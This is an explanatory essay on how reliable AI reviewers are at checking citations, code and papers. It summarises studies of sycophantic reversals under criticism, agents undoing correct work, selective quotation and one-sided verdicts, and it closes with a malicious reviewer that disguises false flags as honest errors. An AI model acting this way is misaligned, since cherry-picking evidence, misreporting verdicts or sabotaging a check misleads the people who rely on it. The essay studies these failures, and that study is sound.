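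The reviewer's tone is no better a guide. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, studied an auditor that doesn't know the right answer and checks only whether a model's reasoning supports its conclusion. They compared polite and forceful versions of the auditor but didn't test whether a warning to be sceptical would help. On mathematics problems where a user had suggested a wrong answer, forceful criticism raised all six models' accuracy by 2.6 to 6.4 points. The auditor could often point to a definite error, such as working that came to 45 when the final answer was 50.

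A polite auditor could do harm in the same setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that some property fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. The auditor praised the working, then suggested that a "setup fee" might explain the user's figure of $11,403. The model then added this fee, which was not in the problem.

Forceful criticism was often more harmful than polite criticism on questions about cause and effect, which depend more on judgement than mathematics problems do. It raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers by 14.8 percentage points and didn't help it correct any more errors. GPT-4o hardly reacted to the change of tone. These models are old, but the difference between mathematics and causal questions is useful for citation checking. A checker can verify an objection about a number in a table, as with a mathematics problem, while an objection based on an over-strict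 reading is more like a causal question.

### Asking for evidence, and recording it early

A rule about what counts as evidence seems to work better than a general warning. Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work unless they could present new evidence that could be checked independently. With GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this rule cut the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work from 41.9% to 13.2%.

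That effect is much larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found, and it occurred in newer models. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The test didn't measure how many valid complaints the rule would have blocked. The rule also might not stop a reviewer that quotes the earlier blood-pressure trial, because anyone can check that the quotation is in the paper.

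Bui tested a method that avoids much of this trade-off. Before reading any criticism, the agent writes down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each claim. It then compares each complaint with this record. With this method, the five models together spoiled 9 of 75 correct reports instead of 41, and fixed 23 of 25 flawed reports instead of 24. In code review, the share of correct verdicts that they withdrew fell from 12.2% to 0.02%.

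Timing was essential, because when the agents wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 34 of the 75 correct reports. Bui's explanation is that an agent that has read an objection tends to write a record that agrees with it.

The equivalent in citation checking would be to write down the sentence that supports each claim before opening the review. If the reviewer then quotes the earlier trial, the checker can compare the quote with the finding for adults under 60 already in the notes. This helps only if the original check was correct. In a test on financial questions, some of the smaller Gemini models recorded a wrong calculation and did not correct it when the user offered a helpful hint. Bui also tested only Google's models, and works for Google.

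The note has to be based on the source itself. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files and compared agents that read the files with agents that relied on another agent's report. With one set of forgeries, an agent was fooled in 1 of 180 cases when it opened the files itself and in 75 of 180 when it relied on a weaker agent's report. Some other forgeries nearly always fooled agents that read the files themselves. Opening the source therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker will spot a forgery, but it gives the checker a chance to notice details that a summary leaves out.

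### People who read a wrong verdict

People can also accept a false alarm. DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that AI fact-checks lowered people's belief in true headlines when the model had wrongly marked them false. AI models have improved since then and should make that mistake less often, but readers haven't necessarily become better at noticing it.

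An obvious remedy is to give people time to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, did this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each participant received 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. 75% of GPT-4's answers were correct, and the researchers told participants that the answers were correct most of the time but not always.

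After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research was of some use, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But their final accuracy was 73% in one group and 74% in the other, no better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

This may be because many participants, by their own accounts, treated a failure to find contradicting information as confirmation. One wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct, writing that there was nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

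One of the two groups also received six research questions with each answer, suggested by the same model, but it did no better than the other group. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A reviewer's advice on how to check its own objection may be similarly unhelpful, even if it is meant to help.

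The study tested answers to difficult questions, not verdicts on citations, and its participants were not experts. Checking a citation is usually easier because the person knows which document to open. They can still go wrong in the same way if they check the objection instead of the citation. For example, the earlier blood-pressure trial did have the result the reviewer reported, so someone who looks it up may wrongly count that against the citation.

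## How can accurate quotations misrepresent a source?

A reviewer can defend a wrong citation by quoting the source accurately and leaving out the text that contradicts the claim. In the blood-pressure example, the wrong claim was "The drug works in adults." Suppose the paper's results section reads: "Blood pressure fell in participants under 60. It did not change in older participants." The reviewer marks the citation as supported, quotes the first sentence in full and omits the second. The quotation comes from the right trial, and a program that searches the paper for its exact words will find them.

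Even an alert checker who notices the words "under 60" and wonders about older adults can't tell from the sentence whether the researchers tested any. The same sentence could equally appear in a paper about a trial that enrolled only younger adults.

The same quotation is good evidence for the correct claim, "The drug worked in adults under 60." An honest reviewer checking that claim would also quote only the first sentence, because the older group has no bearing on it. Whether a quotation is cherry-picked depends on the claim it is used to support, so a checker can't tell from the quotation alone.

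### What one quotation can prove

A quotation can prove that a source contains a statement, but not that the rest of the source is consistent with it. If a reviewer quotes a paper's statement that a drug is effective, for example, a checker would have to read all the results, including any tables and supplementary files, to be sure that the paper doesn't limit the effect to younger adults.

As a result, a correct flag is easier to verify than a correct pass. A reviewer that flags "works in adults" can quote the sentence about older participants, and the checker only has to confirm that it describes this trial. A reviewer that passes the claim about adults under 60 can't offer equally short proof, because its verdict depends partly on finding nothing that contradicts the claim. Missed errors are all among the passes, which are the verdicts the checker has the least evidence to judge.

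The checker could ask a second model whether the reviewer left anything out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a similar task in medicine, where one model, the judge, compares AI-drafted consultation notes with the transcripts. From notes they had checked and repaired, they made 298 copies with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. Across eight versions, the judge scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

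Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes of every kind. Two versions with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes. These judges all came from one family of models and did not reason step by step. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the versions with a Gemini model, the gap remained, although one version caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

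Models may overlook omissions because a missing fact leaves no text for them to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify text removed from a document, supports this explanation. Models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, and worse when there were fewer omissions. A reviewer that stops quoting at the end of a sentence leaves no such marker, and it may have omitted only one sentence that matters.

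Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, a single prompt that did this caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. To check citations this way, the second model would have to list everything the paper reports about the drug's effect and compare the list with the reviewer's quotations. This may be easier than checking a clinical note, because the claim narrows what to look for. But it requires rereading the paper, which the reviewer was supposed to make unnecessary.

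### How searching for support weakens evidence

Selection also affects how much a quotation should persuade the checker, and we can roughly estimate the effect with a simple model. Suppose a paper contains *n* independent passages that could bear on a claim. If the paper as a whole supports the claim, each passage seems to support it with probability 0.6. If the paper doesn't support the claim, each passage still seems to support it with probability 0.1, perhaps because the passage is ambiguous out of context.

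If the checker draws one passage at random and it seems to support the claim, the odds that the citation is right rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A reviewer that searches all *n* passages for a supporting one gives the checker much less information, because the checker learns only that at least one such passage exists. The probability that there is none is 0.4ⁿ if the citation is right and 0.9ⁿ if it is wrong, so the odds rise by a factor of

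(1 − 0.4ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The next table applies this to the earlier report, in which 4 of the 40 citations are wrong. Before the checker reads a quotation, the chance that any one citation is wrong is 10%.

| Passages the reviewer could choose from | Factor by which the odds rise | Chance that the citation is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 8.9% |
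| 50 | 1.005 | 9.95% |

When the reviewer has 50 passages to choose from, the quotation is almost no evidence that the citation is correct, because the reviewer would find something to quote 99.5% of the time even if the citation were wrong.

A checker who asks an honest reviewer to "find the passage that supports this claim" should discount the result as heavily as if the reviewer had meant to mislead, because in either case the reviewer looks only for supporting passages.

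Asking for more quotations helps only if the reviewer has to quote a good share of the source. Three passages drawn at random that all seemed to support the claim would multiply the odds that it is right by 216, but three that a reviewer picked out of 50 would multiply them by only about 1.13. Ten picked out of 50 would multiply the odds by about 41, because few wrong claims would have that many passages that seemed to support them.

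Learning about the remaining passages can matter even more. If the reviewer reports that only one of a short paper's five relevant passages seems to support the claim, the odds fall to 0.23 times their earlier value. The same sentence can therefore multiply the odds by 6, 2.4 or 0.23, depending on how the checker came to see it.

The exact numbers don't hold for real papers because the model assumes that the reviewer never overlooks a supporting passage, that the checker knows *n*, and that all supporting passages are equally convincing. It also assumes that passages are independent, but a paper's abstract, results and discussion often repeat the same finding. Fifty sentences may therefore give only five or ten separate chances to find support, which makes a selected quotation more informative than the last row of the table suggests.

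The assumed 0.1 is probably too low for claims that are partly true. The claim "The drug works in adults" is wrong, but several sentences in the paper will describe the real benefit to younger adults. If each passage seemed to support the wrong claim with probability 0.4, a random passage would multiply the odds that the claim is right by only 1.5, and a passage selected from five would multiply them by 1.07. Quotations are therefore least useful for catching overstatements, which are also the errors readers are most likely to miss when they look quickly at the source.

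### When silence is bad news

The calculation gives the checker no information about the passages the reviewer left out. Economists have pointed out that a reader who knows someone is selecting the evidence can also draw conclusions from what is missing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold any fact about a product but can't misstate one, much like a reviewer that selects quotations but never alters them. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and each reasons correctly about the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

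The salesman can always disclose everything, and will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer at least as optimistic. A buyer who understands this can't overestimate the product on average, so no report can leave the buyer more optimistic than full disclosure would. The salesman therefore gains nothing by hiding facts. In practice, the buyer avoids overestimating the product by assuming that anything withheld is bad.

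A checker can use the same reasoning if they know what the reviewer could have shown. Suppose the paper's abstract mentions two age groups, under 60 and over 60, and the checker has read it. If the reviewer quotes a result only for the younger group, the checker should suspect that the result for the older group was unfavourable. If the checker doesn't know that the trial had an older group, they have no reason to notice that its result is missing. Knowing that the reviewer selects its evidence isn't enough. (An opposing reviewer that quoted the missing sentence would spare the checker this guesswork.)

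Limited space weakens the reasoning further. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of *N* facts. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. This buyer still knows *N*. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer can't verify *N*, but did not explore it.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a receiver who can't verify how much data a sender had or whether the sender left any out. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to exaggerate, then present a large body of evidence with the mix of good and bad results expected if the exaggerated claim were true. A reviewer that followed this strategy would include some mild reservations in its report, so reservations aren't a sign that the report is balanced.

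The checker also needs to know what the reviewer wants. Milgrom's salesman always wants to sell more, so the buyer knows which way to correct. But a reviewer may leave something out without any such aim, for example because a search result showed it only the first sentence. A checker who assumed that every omission hid bad news would also reject the correct claim about adults under 60, even though the reviewer had no reason to mention the older group there.

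People correct for selection only partly, even when they know how much evidence the sender had to choose from. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a version of Milgrom's model on 414 students in New York. A sender drew balls from an urn that was either red or yellow and showed some of them to a receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when the estimate was higher. The best balls to show were marked A, and these made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one.

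When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, the receivers' average estimate was 0.82, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, their average estimate fell to 0.64. If every sender had shown the best ball available, the correct estimate would have been about 0.50, because 50 draws from a yellow urn also include at least one A 99.5% of the time.

Some senders avoided showing high balls from a yellow urn, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, which made an A somewhat more informative than the theory predicts. The receivers were still too trusting. For a given ball, they lowered their estimates by about 17 percentage points when the sender had 50 balls instead of one, but they should have lowered them by about 26 given how the senders actually behaved. After every round, the receivers also learned the colour of the urn and saw all the balls the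 sender had drawn, an advantage few checkers have.

The experiment also supports the earlier point about asking for more quotations. Farina and colleagues measured how closely the best possible estimate would track the colour of the urn, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When senders had 10 balls, letting them show up to three instead of one raised this figure from 0.43 to 0.82. When they had 50, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.39. They add that forcing senders to show a fixed number of balls achieves little when there are plenty to choose from. Requiring reviewers to support every verdict with a quotation likewise achieves little when the source is long.

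### One-sided verdicts with both sides in view

An AI reviewer can also give a one-sided account of a source without trying to persuade anyone. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that human annotators gathered. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The annotators had labeled 150 of the claims "conflicting", and each judge received the evidence for both sides.

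One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. "The drug works in adults" has the same structure, because the evidence supports the claim for one group and contradicts it for another.

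Xu then tested four newer models individually. The main instructions strongly favoured the right answer, "conflicting". They defined it in detail, told the judge not to reduce mixed evidence to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. The table shows how often each judge chose one side of the mixed evidence.

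| Judge | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

Some of the judges chose one side even in cases where they could recognise evidence for both. Xu showed each judge the same claims and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict, and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 cases in which it had chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly, they reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance, so it is unclear from this test whether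 they also recognised the conflict.

An AI reviewer's answer therefore depends heavily on the question. When Xu asked these two models for a verdict, their answers often left out evidence that they could quote when asked about it directly. Someone who asks only whether a source supports a claim may get a one-sided answer, even if the reviewer could have quoted the missing sentence.

Having the judge list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict corrected, at best, about half of the one-sided verdicts. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on mixed claims, but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still chose a side, its own list included evidence against its verdict.

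The percentages depend on the annotators' labels, which may be unreliable for conflicting claims. When two people independently labelled 20 claims using the same written rules, they never both labelled the same claim as conflicting. Some of the one-sided verdicts may therefore be defensible. The effect of the instructions is more certain, because Xu compared each judge with itself on the same claims.

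The figures also don't separate wrong "refuted" verdicts from wrong "supported" ones. In a citation check, a wrong "refuted" verdict would become a flag, and a wrong "supported" verdict would become a missed error.

### A slanted search that barely changed the verdicts

*Cherry-pick Override* suggests that AI judges handle mixed evidence badly even when they can see all of it. But an earlier experiment found that slanted evidence had surprisingly little effect on verdicts. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim. HerO then searches for documents that resemble the article, turns what it finds into questions and answers, and gives a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund told the model to write an article that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides,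 and ran each version on 500 AVeriTeC claims.

The slant substantially changed which documents the search found. Any two versions shared only 42% to 56% of the documents they found between them. Bakke and Heggelund describe this as about half of each version's documents being unique to it, but if the versions found equal numbers of documents, the unique share would be roughly 30% to 40%.

The verdicts changed much less. The version that searched for support gave 4 percentage points more "supported" verdicts and 4 points fewer "refuted" ones than the unmodified system. In the other two versions, no category changed by more than 0.8 points.

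These results are compatible with Xu's because the two experiments measured different things. Xu counted wrong verdicts on claims with mixed evidence, while Bakke and Heggelund measured how far the totals moved across all claims. A system that always picks a side can give stable verdicts and still be wrong about every mixed claim. HerO came close to always picking a side. By Xu's count, the annotators had labelled 38 of these 500 claims as conflicting and 35 as lacking evidence, but the unmodified HerO used each of those labels only 12 times.

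The annotators considered the other 427 claims simply supported or refuted. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that different searches for such claims may find different documents that all support the same verdict, or that the verdict may depend on a few key pieces of evidence that every version finds. The model's memory probably doesn't explain the stability, because when Bakke and Heggelund asked the same model for verdicts without any documents, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500 claims.

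More individual verdicts may also have changed than the totals show. A net gain of 20 "supported" verdicts could mean that 20 claims changed to "supported", or that 60 changed to it and 40 changed from it. For one claim, about a politician's links to hospice fraud, the unmodified system and the three modified versions gave three different verdicts between them. The version that searched for refutation barely changed the totals, but its overall benchmark score fell from 0.518 to 0.49, which also suggests that some verdicts changed.

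The supportive slant was also weaker than Bakke and Heggelund intended. For 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, the model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused at least once to write in support.

A reviewer that chooses its own quotations controls what the final judge reads and can leave out every contrary passage. For citation checking, this is its most important difference from HerO, where the slanted article only guided the search. Documents that contradicted the article could still appear in the results, and the system did not remove them before giving its verdict. In the blood-pressure example, a slanted search would probably still return the results section with both sentences in it. The checker would lose the second sentence only if the reviewer left it out of the quotations.

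## How often do AI reviewers err when nobody is attacking them?

### How common bad citations are

References to works that don't exist are still rare in published research. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran an automated checker on accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). They counted a reference as bad only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and usually fewer than 1% of references were bad. But reference lists are long, and in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two bad references.

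Nonexistent references are becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 confirmed nonexistent references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

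These estimates depend on the accuracy of the checker that produced them. An automated checker that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 200 would report a fabrication rate of 0.5% even if every reference were genuine. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a much larger error in its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The new version puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012.

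None of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged was a fabrication. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined the identifiers of real papers to the text that followed, so the lookups failed. It had also mistaken fragments of tables for references. It missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted no citations. İlter settled the doubtful cases in the new audit with help from Claude, and no second person independently checked those verdicts. However, an automatic search found the right work for 652 of the 939 flagged citations, so the main correction doesn't depend on those verdicts.

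Citations of real works that don't support the claim are much more common, and were common long before chatbots. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations in medical journals misrepresented their source, and that 11.9% did so seriously. The total error rate varied widely between studies, but the lowest was still 6.7%. The invented report, with 4 of its 40 citations wrong, is therefore not far from what human authors have produced.

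### Checking whether a reference exists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems recognise faulty references, using two collections. The first contained 3,586 clean entries from bibliographic databases and 2,500 fakes made by altering real entries, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author. The second contained 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones found in real manuscripts and public records. The table gives the share of correct references that each system flagged and the share of faulty ones that it passed.

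| System | False alarms, clean entries | False alarms, real manuscripts | Missed errors, altered entries | Missed errors, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 1.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

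GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on clean entries but flagged nearly half of the correct references from real manuscripts, where references are often incomplete or oddly formatted. Anyone who had tested it only on the clean entries would have chosen it for a low false alarm rate that didn't hold on real manuscripts. GPTZero's false alarm rate also nearly tripled on the correct references from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered entries are a good stand-in for real errors because GPTZero caught the same share of both, but that comparison doesn't cover false alarms.

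GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in this test, compared with the 99% its makers state, partly because Shi and colleagues also count a wrong year or venue as a fault. Shi and colleagues built the system that did best, so they have a stake in the result. They add that general-purpose models told to search the web did not reliably do so, which means some of the errors in the table may be guesses from memory.

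Many tests of citation-checking tools measure only one kind of error. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 invented citations from NeurIPS papers. Its developers did not test it on genuine citations, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five available tools and found them useful as early warnings. They blame the tools' mistakes on misread references, gaps in the databases and inconsistent results.

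### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how well AI reviewers judge whether a source supports a claim, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*. They generated a long report on 25 subjects, from sourdough baking to black holes, and deliberately spoiled about 60% of its claims. One spoiled claim cites a calculus textbook for the statement that a Taylor series, which mathematicians use to approximate functions, is a finite sum of terms. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it is relevant to the claim but doesn't support it.

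Each of eight models judged 624 pairs of claim and source for both relevance and support, making 1,248 decisions per model. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the summary scores that Leung and colleagues published for each model. The models are listed from most lenient to most severe on support.

| Model | Supported claims rejected (false alarms) | Unsupported claims accepted (missed errors) | Relevant sources rejected |
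|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 3% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 3% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 2% | 25% |

(Papers on this subject use "false positive" in opposite senses. Leung and colleagues mean a bad citation that the model accepts, and Shi and colleagues mean a good one that it flags.)

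Every model wrongly rejected supported claims at a higher rate than it wrongly accepted unsupported ones. The severe models caught nearly every wrong citation but also rejected a third to a half of the right ones. Neither a model's maker nor its price is much of a guide to how readily it rejects claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company but differ by 17 percentage points on supported claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest but was not clearly more accurate.

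The table probably understates how often the models miss errors, because Leung and colleagues planted most of the errors, and planted errors can be easy to spot. The models rejected nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, and about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as a mixture of true and false details. The column on relevance is harder to interpret. Under the instructions, relevance depended partly on whether the source supported the claim, so a model could reasonably reject a relevant source that contradicted the claim. A panel of six models chose the correct answers, and a person then reviewed the panel's decisions. Two of the eight models in the table, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also on that panel.

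The same data hint that AI-generated text often cites sources that don't fully support it. Leung and colleagues left about 40% of the claims untouched, yet only 18.4% of all the pairs counted as supported. More than half of the untouched claims therefore seem to have lacked full support too.

An AI reviewer's errors don't have to lean strongly in one direction. To choose a model for grading answers against a list of requirements, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI legal research, compared three candidates with a panel of three attorneys on 341 graded items. It chose GPT-5.4, partly because that model's errors were balanced, at 5.6% in one direction and 7.0% in the other. Grading against a written list is easier than reading a source for whatever might bear on a claim, but the example shows that developers can measure how models lean and choose one that leans less.

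### Criticism of papers, agents and code

Looking for any kind of flaw is harder than looking only for bad citations. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI reviewers. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important, and backed by enough evidence from the reviewer.

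| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure even though more of its criticisms were wrong, because the correct ones more often dealt with something important. That makes it useful to someone who wants ideas for improving a paper. The first column matters more to someone who will act on each criticism without checking it, and in that column about one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they gave the same answer on correctness only 86% of the time.

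The percentages also don't reflect how many criticisms each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, while the human referees had no limit. The best-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did.

The AI reviewers repeatedly said that something was missing from a paper that contained it, a mistake that would be especially harmful in citation checking. The scientists complained of this in 37 of their 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction in its methods, with an equation. Kim and colleagues explain that when the files are too long for a model to hold at once, it summarises them and loses details. A citation reviewer that did this would mistakenly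 report that a source never mentions a result, and the checker would have to find the passage to prove it wrong.

Kim and colleagues also built an automated version of their test, which scores newer models. About 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but it raised only 27% of the valid points that human referees had made. Gemini 3.0 Pro met the standards less often (53%) but raised more of the referees' points (38%). A reviewer whose criticisms are nearly always good can still miss most of a paper's problems, so high precision is no reason to assume that the paper has no other problems.

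An AI reviewer can also flag a real error but explain it badly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), data scientists assessed 1,131 criticisms that AI judges had made of individual steps taken by customer-service and data-analysis agents. They found that 555 criticisms were entirely right, 289 pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 287 pointed to steps that were fine. Precision was 75% if only the location counts and 49% if the explanation must also be right.

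This difference matters when a checker tests the reviewer's explanation rather than the citation itself. Suppose a reviewer correctly flags "The drug works in adults" as wrong, but says the reason is that the trial had too few participants. The checker finds that the trial was large, dismisses the flag, and leaves the wrong citation in place. More thinking time helped with both problems. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's criticisms that were unwarranted was 41% at low reasoning effort and 16% at high. Pisupati and colleagues did not count the errors that the judges overlooked.

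The worst results come from computer code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models 1,090 correct and 1,090 wrong pieces of finished work to accept or reject. Each correct piece was paired with a wrong one that the same model had produced for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but on average they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Five of the ten models appear below.

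| Reviewer | Correct code rejected (false alarms) | Wrong code accepted (missed errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.2% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4% | 40.4% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct and wrong code almost equally often, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected wrong code about three times as often as correct code, which made its rejections more informative, but it still accepted most of the wrong code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Seven of the ten reviewers were strongly biased towards acceptance, whereas the AI reviewers of chip designs in *RTLReviewBench* routinely rejected correct work. A model's bias in one kind of review is evidently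 a poor predictor of its bias in another.

The reviewers in this experiment probably did so much worse than those in Leung and colleagues' because the errors were an author model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The model had submitted each piece of work as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so the obvious mistakes were already gone. Wrong citations may be similarly hard to spot in a text that a capable model has already checked. The comparison isn't exact, because hidden tests decided which code was correct, and models had written the instructions from those tests. In some cases a reviewer may have accepted code that was a fair reading of an unclear request.

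### Why most flags can be wrong

A reviewer's precision depends on both these error rates and the share of citations that are wrong. Take a reviewer that catches 90% of wrong citations and flags 10% of right ones. In the report with 40 citations, of which 4 are wrong, it raises on average 3.6 true flags (0.9 × 4) and 3.6 false ones (0.1 × 36). About half of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it judges 90% of citations correctly.

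In general, if a share *r* of the citations is wrong and the reviewer flags a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, then

precision = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The next table uses the same reviewer, with *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and varies only the share of wrong citations in a batch of 1,000.

| Citations that are wrong | True flags | False alarms | Precision | Passed citations that are wrong |
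|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 75% | 3.6% |

The top row is close to the situation of a conference checking for invented references, and the bottom row to that of a medical editor checking for claims that the cited sources don't support. A careful author therefore gets the least trustworthy flags, because there are few real errors to find and most of the flags are false alarms.

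Published precision figures can mislead for this reason, since test collections usually contain far more errors than ordinary texts. In Leung and colleagues' test, about 82% of the pairs were unsupported, and 93% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected were in fact unsupported. With the same error rates, it would raise about 3.9 true flags and 11.6 false ones on the report with 40 citations, a precision of 25%. Existence checks have the same problem. When 14% of the references were faulty, about 75% of the flags from CiteAudit's own system were right, but only about 16% would be right if 1% of the references were faulty.

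A reviewer with a precision of 16% can still be useful. In the batch with 2% wrong citations, the checker opens 116 sources instead of 1,000 and finds 18 of the 20 errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each flag takes to check. At ten minutes each, the 98 false alarms would take more than 16 hours, and a checker who gives up halfway, or starts dismissing flags without opening the sources, loses much of the benefit.

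### What the number of flags can't reveal

Honest reviewers raise so many false alarms that a malicious reviewer can easily pass its own off as mistakes. Suppose a perfect reviewer examines the report with 40 citations, flags the four wrong ones and passes the rest. A malicious reviewer instead flags four correct citations and passes the other 36, including the four wrong ones. Both return the same number of flags, but a checker who replaces every flagged citation without looking at it ends up with no errors in the first case and, if the replacements are wrong, eight in the second.

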